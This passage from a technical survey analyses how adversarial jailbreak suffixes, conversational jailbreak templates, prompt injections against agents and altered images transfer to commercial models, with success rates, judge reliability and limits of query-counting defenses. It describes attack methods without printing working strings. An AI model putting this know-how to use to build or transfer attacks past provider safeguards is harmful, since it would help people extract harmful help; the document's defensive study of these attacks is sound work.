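|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

Independence is a much better approximation in this case. The 5 percent figure comes from only five successes, so the predictions are uncertain, but the shape of the curve also supports independence. To reproduce the observed totals, each suffix would need a success rate of about 5 percent at 25 suffixes and 3 percent at 100, a small decline that occurs as the easier requests drop out. The generator's suffixes may have been more varied than the four from 2023. There may also have been few requests that Llama-2-13B-Chat refused whatever the suffix.

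On closed models, Rajput and Subramanyam again counted a request as a success if any of 100 suffixes worked. Their suffixes succeeded on 99 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45 percent of requests to GPT-4o, where the strongest earlier generator reached 22 percent. These figures are much higher than the transfer rate τ for a single submission. If every request is equally difficult, 45 percent after 100 attempts is compatible with an average of 0.6 percent per suffix. The average would be higher if the successes were concentrated on a few easy requests.

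The attacker also has to send the same forbidden request up to 100 times with different suffixes. A stateful defense that compares whole inputs might miss this, but one that compares parts of inputs could match the request on the second attempt. If it blocked every repeat, the attacker's success rate would fall to the rate for a single suffix.

### A re-examination of universal transfer

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested how widely such suffixes transfer. They ran three separate searches on each group of open models that Zou and colleagues had used, then tried the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They measured the increase in harmful answers over the rate without a suffix, so requests that a model would have answered anyway did not count. They also used a more varied set of requests, because 25 of the original ones contained the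 word "bomb".

They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Among the open models, the results depended largely on how the developers had trained them to refuse. Some developers only show a model examples of good answers, including refusals. Others add preference training, which teaches the model to favor answers that people or other models rate more highly. The suffixes transferred to several models trained only on examples but failed almost completely on those with preference training for safety. On three of these, Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B-β, the average increase in attack success was zero. Suffixes did not transfer between the smaller and larger Llama 2 models in either direction.

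Preference-trained models were also difficult to attack directly. Suffixes built on Llama-2-13B raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Meade and colleagues built three suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 together, and two of the three drew no harmful answers from either model. Zou and colleagues had reported a success rate of 84 percent for a suffix built on the 7B version. The two groups used different requests and judged success differently, but the search is also erratic and may find a strong suffix in one run and none in the next.

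An average over several runs reflects a typical attempt, but an attacker can run the search many times on open models and keep the best suffix. Meade and colleagues claim only that the search does not reliably find transferable suffixes for preference-trained models, not that none exist.

The weak transfer to GPT-4 has several possible explanations. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected their published examples to stop working. OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 against such strings or put a filter in front of it without announcing either. Meade and colleagues said they did not discuss closed models at length because of this uncertainty.

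### Nonsense strings on newer models

Better search methods have raised attack success on GPT-3.5 far more than on its successors. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the search to also penalize answers that start by agreeing and then refuse or turn harmless. They built one universal suffix on Vicuna-7B and compared it with a suffix from the 2023 method.

| Target | 2023 method | TAO-Attack |
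|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4% | 6% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0% | 4% |

The test requests included the 25 that the search had used to build the suffix, which favors the attacker. Even so, the new method failed on more than 90% of requests to each of the three newer closed models. A version that builds a separate suffix for each request succeeded every time on three open models, including Vicuna-7B. The search itself therefore worked, and the attack failed on the newer closed models because the suffix did not transfer to them.

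An operator can also filter out nonsense strings without storing any queries, because language models assign them low probability. The filter rejects text whose perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a model, exceeds a threshold. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, tested such a filter on four open models, giving each search 15 seconds. With the filter at its most lenient setting, the 2023 method succeeded on between 1 and 32 percent of requests, depending on the model. Their method, which looks for short readable phrases, succeeded on 85 percent or more. The filter acts on the first submission, so it lowers τ itself, but only for attackers who use improbable text.

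### Readable text on newer models

Lian and colleagues also tested their readable suffixes on closed models. On GPT-4.1, their best version succeeded on 46.7 percent of requests, compared with 31.3 percent for a transferred suffix from the 2023 method. GPT-4.1 complied with 16.3 percent of the requests without any attack, so the suffixes account for only part of either figure. On GPT-5, the two versions of the new method succeeded on 1.67 and 18.67 percent of requests, while the plain requests and all the earlier methods in the comparison scored zero.

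The 18.67 percent rate is the highest of four results that Lian and colleagues got by testing different settings on GPT-5. The other three ranged from 1.67 to 16.67 percent. An attacker who builds everything offline cannot compare settings this way, so 18.67 percent is somewhat optimistic as a zero-query transfer rate.

It also describes GPT-5 together with a filter. Lian and colleagues report that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, blocked many of the answers after the model had begun to comply. But the notice they reproduce gives the cause as "the prompt triggering Azure OpenAI's content management policy", so the filter may have reacted to the request instead. In either case, the same suffixes might succeed more often on a service without that filter, or less often on one with a stricter filter.

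Longer readable texts have transferred much better to some closed models. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic search to write templates that place a harmful request at the end of an invented conversation, which the attacker sends as one submission. The search ran against gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and used its answers to improve the templates. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues then sent 40 attacks that had earned the highest harm score on that model, unchanged, to five closed models. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 5, where 4 means nearly complete harmful help and 5 means complete help.

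| Target | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% |

The gap between providers is unlikely to be due to chance. With 40 attacks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 55 to 82 percent for GPT-5 and from about 9 to 32 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The two Claude models differ by one successful attack. The source model and GPT-5 come from the same company, which might have helped the attacks transfer, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash was just as vulnerable. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues credit Anthropic's training for the lower rates on Claude, but a filter around the model could produce the same refusals, and their test cannot separate the two explanations.

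The percentages cover only attacks that had fully succeeded on the source model, which the search achieved for 72 percent of its 50 requests. If the transfer rate stays the same, an attacker's chance of success on GPT-5 with a request chosen in advance would therefore be closer to 50 percent than to 70.

Even 50 percent is far above the 18.67 percent that Lian and colleagues measured on GPT-5 in a paper that also appeared in May 2026. The two papers may have used different requests, filters and judges, so longer text may not explain the whole gap. Still, an operator who had tested only suffixes would have concluded that a query-counting defense could stop at least four attacks in five, while the results for conversational templates suggest it could stop at most about half.

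### Prompt injection against AI agents

Nonsense strings have transferred poorly to the newest agents too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents handle email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace messages. The attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a calendar entry. A program then checks whether the agent carried out the unauthorized action, such as sending a particular email, so no one has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

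Hofer and colleagues surrounded the hidden instruction with strings built using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They kept strings that had worked on that model at least once and tried them on seven others. One set was task-specific, and the other was universal. On three larger Qwen models, the attacks succeeded between 22 and 36 percent of the time. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both sets stayed below 2 percent. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the task-specific strings succeeded 1.9 percent of the time and the universal ones 7.7 percent. The rates would probably be lower for strings that had not been selected for working on Qwen3-4B.

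They also ran a query attack in which a language model rewrote readable instructions in response to the target's behavior. Against GPT-5, it succeeded in almost 5 percent of trials, compared with less than 1 percent for the transferred strings. Its universal version succeeded at least once on 30 percent of the tested combinations of user task and attacker goal. Most of the measured risk to GPT-5 in this setting therefore came from queries, which a stateful defense might detect. The conversational jailbreaks, by contrast, succeeded on GPT-5 without any prior queries to it. The low transfer rates for prompt injection were measured only for nonsense strings from one small model, and readable injections could transfer more often.

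### How much the success rates depend on the judge

Most jailbreak studies use a language model or classifier to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the choice of judge can greatly change the result. When Rajput and Subramanyam scored an older attack on Llama-2-13B-Chat with two automatic judges, its success rate was 28 percent with one and 65 percent with the other.

A harmful-looking answer may also be of little use to the attacker. Rajput and Subramanyam asked four researchers to rate answers that an automatic judge had marked as successful attacks, 20 obtained with each generator. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers obtained with the earlier generator averaged 3.6 for relevance and 3.8 for harmfulness, compared with 4.6 and 4.3 for the new one. From this small sample, Rajput and Subramanyam concluded that a considerable share of the earlier generator's successes barely addressed the request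 or gave little usable detail.

Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to rate each attempt in their query attack, and they could check its ratings against what the agents had done. When it rated an attack on GPT-5 as successful, the agent had carried out the action only 29 percent of the time. Some overcounting was to be expected, because the judge saw only the agent's first response and gave credit for an apparent intention to comply. Jailbreak studies that rely on a similar judge usually have no record of actions to check its ratings against.

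The judge matters especially for the conversational templates because Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used gpt-oss-120B as the source model, the judge that guided the search and the judge of the final results. The search may therefore have favored answers that this judge overrates. On GPT-5, the success rate falls from 70 to 17.5 percent if only the highest score counts as a success. They applied the same judge to every target, so the difference between providers is more reliable than the absolute rates.

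Publication introduces another bias, which would make typical attacks look stronger than they are. Researchers who propose a new attack have reason to report the targets and settings on which it does best, and an attack that transfers nowhere may never become a paper. Meade and colleagues did publish a largely negative result, but this is unusual. A criminal or a government with a better attack has no reason to publish it, however, so the best available attack may be stronger than any in the literature.

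The targets are also out of date. Rajput and Subramanyam's November 2026 results are for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 and 2024. Even the newest target in these tests, Claude Opus 4.7, had successors by December 2026. Rates measured on older models cannot be carried over to current ones. The trend for nonsense strings is encouraging, but the 70 percent rates for readable templates on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash show that a newer model can resist one kind of text and remain vulnerable to another.

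### What a provider could match across requests

Like the Google Cloud Vision test, these tests reveal little about what the providers noticed. The Azure notice is evidence that Microsoft filters individual requests, but it does not show whether Microsoft compares a request with earlier ones, links accounts that send similar text or bans customers after repeated violations.

A provider can detect a reused suffix by matching its text, whatever request it accompanies, and can warn other providers about it. It can detect the conversational templates in the same way, because much of the invented conversation can stay the same when the attacker changes the request. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues shared their full collection only with the affected providers, who could use it for this kind of matching.

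A blocklist that matches exact suffixes does not stop new ones. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrapSuffix* that a model with a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens allows more than 10^100 different suffixes of 20 tokens. Only a tiny fraction of these would work, but a generator like Rajput and Subramanyam's can produce new candidates faster than a provider could add old ones to the blocklist. An attacker who also pairs each new suffix with a different request leaves little repeated text to match.

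Du and colleagues propose making new suffixes recognizable. They retrain the model so that a search for a suffix either gets stuck or leads to strings containing particular tokens, which the operator can look for. In their tests on open models, this lowered the average attack success rate below 0.01 percent, and they could trace 87.9 percent of suffixes on average. Their attacker refines the suffix using feedback from the defended model. A suffix built entirely on other models would not be steered towards the traps, so these results do not show that the defense protects against transfer.

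A provider can also count an account's harmful requests, whether or not they resemble one another, but how well this works depends on the transfer rate. If each request has the same independent chance τ of succeeding, an attacker who sends different requests until one succeeds can expect (1 − τ)/τ failures first. At 0.6 percent, the lowest average compatible with the GPT-4o result, that is about 165 refused requests, which should stand out in the account's history. At the 18.67 percent that Lian and colleagues measured on GPT-5, the attacker can expect between four and five refusals. At the conversational templates' rate of 70 percent, the expected number is less than one, so the provider would often have no earlier refusal to count.

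Counting queries by account is less useful against prompt injection, because the harmful text arrives through the accounts of innocent users, and banning those accounts would punish the victims. A single poisoned web page might reach thousands of agents that each read it only once, so no one account would show a pattern. The provider would have to compare what agents read across all its customers to notice the repetition.

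## Tests of altered images on commercial multimodal models

Nonsense suffixes now rarely transfer to the newest language models, but altered pictures still do, at least when the attacker only wants the model to describe a picture wrongly. Most multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, use an image encoder to convert each picture into features, a list of numbers summarizing what the picture shows. The language model then works from these features. Many open models use a public encoder such as CLIP. The encoders inside commercial models are secret, but if they have learned similar features from similar pictures, an alteration that misleads several public encoders may mislead the commercial ones too.

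An attacker can also search over pixels more easily than over tokens, because they can follow the gradient in small steps and end up with a picture that still looks ordinary to a person.

### Making one picture resemble another

The attacker starts with two pictures: a source picture x, which people will still recognize, and a goal picture g, which shows what the model should report. The search adjusts the source picture until several public encoders give it nearly the same features as the goal picture. With encoders f₁ to f_M and an alteration δ, the basic version is

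$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[1-\cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\,f_m(g)\big)\Big]\quad\text{with every }|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity, so the sum shrinks as the encoders' outputs for the two pictures become more similar. Using several encoders makes the alteration less likely to exploit a quirk of just one. In most of these experiments, the limit ε is 16 on the 0–255 color scale.

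*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) describes a stronger version that also matches the features of smaller regions. It averages the search over brighter, darker and tinted copies of the image so that the result depends less on how a particular service processes pictures. The surrogates were five public models, three of them versions of CLIP.

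### Results on eleven commercial models

Jia and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of source and goal pictures on each of six commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model described the altered picture and the goal picture in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. On the scale given to GPT-4o, 0.5 means that both descriptions have the same subject, though details may be missing. The attack is targeted, so a wrong description that does not match the goal picture counts as a failure.

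They ran seven earlier methods on the same pictures. The table shows the average across all six models and separate results for two of them.

| Method | Published | Six-model average | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 2025 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| AnyAttack | 2025 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 2025 | 15.9% | 11.6% | 32.4% |
| M-Attack | 2025 | 34.8% | 28.5% | 53.5% |
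| FOA-Attack | 2025 | 39.7% | 35.0% | 58.1% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 2026 | 53.7% | 45.4% | 72.3% |
| MPCAttack | 2026 | 58.9% | 45.3% | 72.4% |
| New method of Jia and colleagues | 2026 | 75.0% | 69.6% | 82.2% |

All the methods except AdvDiffVLM used the same surrogates and the same limit on the alteration, so the spread from 0.1 to 75.0 percent comes almost entirely from how each method searches. An operator who tested only with Chain of Attack would have concluded that a query-counting defense could stop up to 99.9 percent of attacks, when it could stop at most 25 percent of those made with the newest method. The near-zero results also show that the judge, GPT-4o, did not often match unrelated pictures by accident, because otherwise no method could have scored as low as 0.1 percent.

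The 75.0 percent is slightly favorable to the attacker because Jia and colleagues chose three of the method's settings by comparing results on these same six models, which a real zero-query attacker could not do. In August 2026 they tested five newer models that they had not used to choose the settings, again with 1,000 pairs each. The middle column shows results for the better of the two earlier methods they included.

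| Target | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The new method's success rate averaged 66.7 percent. Newer models were not consistently harder to fool. The rate fell from 82.2 percent on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6 percent on Claude Opus 5, and from an average of 68.4 percent on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to 58.9 percent on the three GPT-5.6 models. But it rose from 77.6 percent on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2 percent on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

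### Filtering pictures before the model sees them

An operator can try to erase the alteration by filtering every picture before it reaches the model. Jia and colleagues tried six filters on 100 pairs per model. The new method succeeded 85.5 percent of the time without a filter and 68.8 percent of the time, on average, with one. These 100 pairs were evidently easier than the full set of 1,000, so the drop is more informative than the success rates themselves.

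JPEG compression lowered the rate only to 80.3 percent, while DISCO, a neural network that reconstructs a clean picture, lowered it to 58.7 percent. A simple median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, did almost as well, at 60.5 percent.

Jia and colleagues do not report testing pictures rebuilt to survive the filters, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than the attacks they tested. They also give no figures for how much the filters harm descriptions of ordinary pictures. An operator would need both results before choosing a filter.

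### Misdescribing a picture and breaking a rule

A model that describes a pond full of ducks as rusty metal is still doing what its developer trained it to do, which is to describe what its image features indicate. Its training to refuse harmful requests is not involved. For a jailbreak, the altered picture must change how the language model behaves as well as how it interprets the picture.

The two failures also have different consequences. Misdescription could get a banned picture past an automatic moderator or mislead an agent that acts on what it sees, much as altered photographs changed the top labels from Google Cloud Vision, but it does not give the attacker instructions for doing harm. A model's resistance to one attack does little to predict its resistance to the other. Claude Opus 4.7 gave harmful answers to only 17.5 percent of the conversational templates transferred from an open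 model, but its successor misdescribed 82.2 percent of the altered pictures.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used more than 40 open models to look for pictures that would jailbreak a model whatever harmful request accompanied them. They adjusted each picture to make useful answers to harmful requests as probable as possible. Each picture jailbroke the model it was adjusted on in fewer than 500 steps, but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. A picture adjusted on eight models at once jailbroke all eight and none outside the group.

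Transfer appeared only between models that were almost copies of each other. In one experiment, the surrogate and the targets started from identical weights and differed only in some additional training data. The attack raised a judge's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent on the targets, compared with 87.5 percent on the surrogate. An attack that used eight near-copies of the target as surrogates worked almost as well as a direct one. An outsider would rarely have that many near-copies of a commercial model, although a company that publishes close relatives of its model might supply some.

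One of the near-copies resisted even the group of eight. Its developers had trained the connector, which passes image features into the language model, on its own before training the two together. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the connector matters for transfer. That would also help explain why misdescription transfers so much better than jailbreaks. An attack that matches features only requires the target's connector to work normally, while a jailbreak may depend on how one particular connector translates an unusual picture.

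They also suggest that a picture gives the search too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens has about 10^100 possible values, while one of their pictures has roughly 10^2,000,000. With so many options, the search can easily find a picture that exploits peculiarities of the models under attack, even eight models at once, rather than weaknesses that other models share.

Schaeffer and colleagues state that they do not claim such attacks are impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more elaborate searches. Newer methods have since improved misdescription attacks so much that this 2024 result is weak evidence about what an attacker could achieve in late 2026.

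### Steering a model to one wrong answer

In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) tested a way to catch students who copy homework answers from an AI assistant. For each multiple-choice question with a picture, they chose one wrong option at random and altered the picture to make six open models select it. If the alteration transfers to a commercial assistant, students who copy from that assistant will repeat the planted errors.

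The altered images seldom led commercial models to the planted answer. In development tests on five GPT models, the best settings succeeded 8.7 percent of the time on average, and the highest rate for any single model was 11.6 percent. The main tests used six assistants from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families and counted only questions that the assistant had answered correctly before the image was altered. The average success rate was 8.2 percent on MMBench (general questions about pictures), 3.6 percent on MMMU (expert-level questions) and 1.9 percent on school science questions. The highest rate was 13.7 percent, for GPT-5.4 Nano on MMBench.

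Braun and colleagues allowed the same maximum change of 16 per color value as Jia and colleagues, so the size of the alteration does not explain the gap. The written question is a more likely reason, because the attack worked mainly on questions that the assistant could answer only by looking at the picture and usually failed where the text or general knowledge was enough. The different aim of the search could also explain the gap. Braun and colleagues altered pictures to push complete models towards a particular answer letter, much as Schaeffer and colleagues did with particular answers, whereas Jia and colleagues made one picture's features resemble another's. No experiment has yet separated these two explanations.

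This low transfer rate was still enough to catch students who copy, because a teacher can test many questions and keep the few that work. Questions that fooled an assistant once usually did so again when Braun and colleagues repeated them 30 times. They assembled a 20-question assignment that would flag at least 95 percent of students who copied every answer from any one of three assistants. It would wrongly flag fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students, if the researchers' estimates of how often students choose each wrong option are right. An attacker could select inputs in the same way, but submitting one picture 30 times would create the repetition that stateful defenses are designed to detect.

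### How similar is similar enough?

The choice of success threshold can change the result as much as the choice of attack. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, counted a similarity score of 0.3 as a success and also reported results at stricter thresholds. Their attack finds the parts of an image that matter most by covering small areas and asking a model what it sees. The table shows the version that queries the target model for this step.

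| Target | Score of at least 0.3 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.7 | At least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

On Jia and colleagues' scale, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means that the descriptions share a general theme, while 0.8 means that they have the same subject and closely related details. Many successes were also partial by a second measure. GPT-5's descriptions contained at least one of three keywords for the target image 91 percent of the time, but all three only 22 percent of the time.

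Although lenient, the 0.3 threshold agrees well with human opinion. Three annotators judged 300 descriptions produced by the zero-query version of the attack, without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. By majority vote, they counted 77.7 percent as matching the goal, compared with 79.3 percent for GPT-4o, and the two agreed on 93.7 percent of individual cases. Automated judges are probably more reliable here than in jailbreak studies, because it is much easier to judge whether two short descriptions have the same subject than whether a harmful answer would help a criminal. The stricter threshold of Jia and colleagues may leave out some attacks that people would call successful.

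The best threshold depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants an agent to identify one specific product needs a close match, but one trying to hide a weapon from a moderator may need only a description that omits the weapon. A score for similarity to the goal picture does not measure that omission directly.

Different thresholds cannot explain every disagreement between studies. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, M-Attack succeeded 9 percent of the time. In tests by Jia and colleagues, it succeeded 42.5 percent of the time, even though they used the stricter threshold. Chance is an implausible explanation, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the lower figure is about 5 to 16 percent. The wording of the request is also an unlikely explanation, because four different ways of asking for a description changed the results of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's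 own attack by at most 3 points. The two groups may have run M-Attack on different surrogates. An operator who had seen only the lower figure would have underestimated the model's vulnerability to the version that Jia and colleagues ran.

### One pattern for many pictures

The attacks described so far need a new search for every source picture, and the alteration they find rarely works on any other. On GPT-4o, FOA-Attack succeeded on 93.0 percent of the pictures its alterations were built for. When Lu, Yu and colleagues reused alterations on new pictures, the success rate was only 3.3 percent (*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, 2026).

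Lu and colleagues designed a method for building one pattern that works on many pictures. For each of 100 goal pictures, they built a pattern using 20 photographs and added it, unchanged, to 30 others. The new photographs fooled GPT-4o 61.7 percent of the time, Gemini 2.0 56.7 percent and a Claude 4.5 model 15.9 percent, at the lenient threshold of 0.3. On the 20 photographs used to build the pattern, the rates were 85.5, 75.5 and 25.0 percent. A reusable pattern is therefore weaker than an alteration made for one picture, but once it exists, the attacker can apply it with almost no effort.

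Reusing a faint pattern across images doesn't expose an attacker the way reusing a suffix would, because image detectors ignore faint changes. At GPT-4o's rate, a thousand unrelated photographs carrying such patterns would produce about 617 wrong descriptions, with no two submissions alike. In principle, an operator could detect a shared pattern by averaging many pictures from one account, which would blur the photographs together and leave the pattern. Lu and colleagues do not test such a detector, and an attacker could weaken it by spreading the pictures over many accounts.

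### The ceiling for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol shows what these rates mean for a query-counting defense. In the August test, 614 of 1,000 altered pictures made it describe the goal picture at the first submission, so τ is 61.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 58 to 64 percent. The ceiling on robustness is

$$1-\tau = 1-0.614 = 0.386$$

A defense that acts only on the query history can therefore stop at most 38.6 percent of these attacks. With the best earlier method in the same test, that maximum would have appeared to be 67.7 percent. OpenAI has released newer models since August, and their transfer rates may differ.

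The ceiling applies only to this goal. Braun and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and judging by their counts, it chose the planted wrong answer on 15 of the 255 questions it had previously answered correctly. That is a transfer rate of 5.9 percent and a ceiling of 94.1 percent, for the same model and the same limit on the alteration. A provider estimating how well query counting could protect its model therefore has to specify the attacker's goal.

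If the average input filter reduced the rate on GPT-5.6 Sol in the same proportion as on the six earlier models, τ would fall to about 49 percent and the ceiling for misdescription would rise to about 51 percent. With DISCO, the ceiling would rise to about 58 percent. Both estimates assume an attacker who has not adapted to the filter.

Queries may contribute little to the attacker's success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared a version of their attack that queries the target with a zero-query version that queries an open model instead. Querying the target took 121 queries per picture and raised success from 93 to 97 percent on GPT-5, from 81 to 85 percent on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 64 to 70 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all of those queries contained the same picture with a gray square over about 2 percent of it, so a similarity detector would have a good chance of catching them.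 But even a perfect detector would remove only the extra 4 to 6 points, and with 100 pictures per model, those differences could be partly due to chance. An attack that kept querying the target about pictures that had failed might gain more. On GPT-5.6 Sol it could gain at most 38.6 points, because the first submission already succeeds 61.4 percent of the time.

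## Studies of what raises or lowers the transfer rate

An operator can choose how to train its own model, though not which surrogates attackers use. Training that lowers τ increases the most protection a query-counting defense can provide. To learn what such training should change, researchers have compared many pairs of language models and thousands of suffixes, looking for what successful transfers have in common.

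### Similar models share weaknesses

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 known ways of disguising a request and sent all 10,329 combinations to every model ten times. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 (harmless or useless) to 1 (fully harmful help).

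An input's strength on the surrogate is its average score over the ten answers. It succeeds on the target if the highest of its ten scores there is at least 0.5. This standard is lenient because it lets the attacker submit the same text ten times, which a stateful defense should detect. Success rates measured this way would therefore overstate τ.

To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions. Each layer of a language model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called activations. For every instruction, the researchers found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. If G₁ and G₂ are the sets of neighboring instructions found in the two models, the similarity is

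$$\frac{|G_1\cap G_2|}{|G_1\cup G_2|}$$

A value of 1 means that the models agree completely about which instructions are alike, and 0 means that they share no neighbors.

They then checked how well an input's strength on one model, the surrogate, predicted its success on another, the target. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the surrogate than a randomly chosen input that failed. Guessing would give 0.5. The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs, or 190 pairs after averaging the two directions.

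Very similar models always had high prediction scores, while dissimilar models had both high and low scores. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. High similarity is therefore a warning sign, but an operator can't assume a model is safe just because it differs from every public one.

The prediction score is separate from the transfer rate. It can be close to 1 even when 99 percent of the inputs fail against the target, if the few that succeed are also the strongest on the surrogate. Such a surrogate is useful to an attacker, who can test thousands of inputs offline and submit only the strongest.

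Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, built 100 suffixes on each of 20 open models and measured how often they transferred to the others. They measured similarity between models by centered kernel alignment, the score that Cox and Bunzel suggest for choosing test surrogates. Among related models, more similar pairs had higher transfer rates, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between unrelated families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have lower rates.

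Differences between the targets may explain this. One model, NeuralChat, gave harmful answers to between 60 and 82 percent of the suffixes from each source, while Llama-3 and Phi-2 did so for at most 1 percent. With gaps that large, similarity to the surrogate can explain little of the variation between targets. Angell and colleagues' score compares inputs on the same target, so a target's overall resistance does not affect it.

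Even the correlation of 0.91 may have little to do with similarity. It is based on 26 pairs, 15 of them from the Mistral family and ten from the Llama family. The Mistral models are almost identical by this measure, and suffixes transfer between them at least about 30 percent of the time in every pair. The Llama models are slightly less similar, and the transfer rate is below 20 percent in every pair. Weaker safety training in the Mistral family would produce the same correlation. The researchers also left out a Mistral-family model with unusual results, and including it lowers the correlation to 0.78.

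### Making a surrogate more like its target

Angell and colleagues went beyond correlation by changing the similarity directly. They used distillation, training a surrogate to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also mixed in 5,120 of the surrogate's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. The target received no harmful requests at this stage.

They did this for three pairs of models from different families. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model imitated a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. In all three, inputs that were strong on the surrogate did better on the target after the training. Suffixes built on the retrained surrogates also transferred better than those built on the originals.

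This is good evidence that imitation raises the transfer rate, but weaker evidence that similar activations are the reason, because distillation changes much else about a surrogate, including how it words its answers. Transfer also did not rise in step with similarity during training, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity in only one layer. Testing a surrogate that had imitated an unrelated model would help to separate the explanations.

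The danger to an operator is the same whichever explanation is right. Neither a similarity detector nor a system that counts harmful requests is likely to flag 52,000 different harmless questions. A cap of 1,000 queries a day per account would make the collection take 52 days, but an attacker with 52 accounts could finish in one day. Fewer questions might be enough, since similarity leveled off well before the training ended.

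Angell and colleagues conclude that safeguards trained into a model's weights will remain vulnerable to this approach. They recommend separate classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs, which could also lower τ.

### What a suffix changes inside a model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied individual suffixes instead of pairs of models. On each of four open models, they built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 trials per model. The trials measure how well a suffix carries over to new requests on the same model, so they do not measure τ.

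The analysis relies on the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests:

$$v=\bar a_{\text{harmful}}-\bar a_{\text{harmless}}$$

Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that adding this vector to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. The direction therefore helps to cause refusals. Ball and colleagues derived three measures from it:

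- Refusal connectivity is how strongly a request's activations point in the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix.
- Suffix push is how far the suffix moves the activations back along that direction, away from refusal.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves them in all other directions.

The table shows how each measure relates to success in a statistical model that includes all three. A positive number means higher values go with more success.

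| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |

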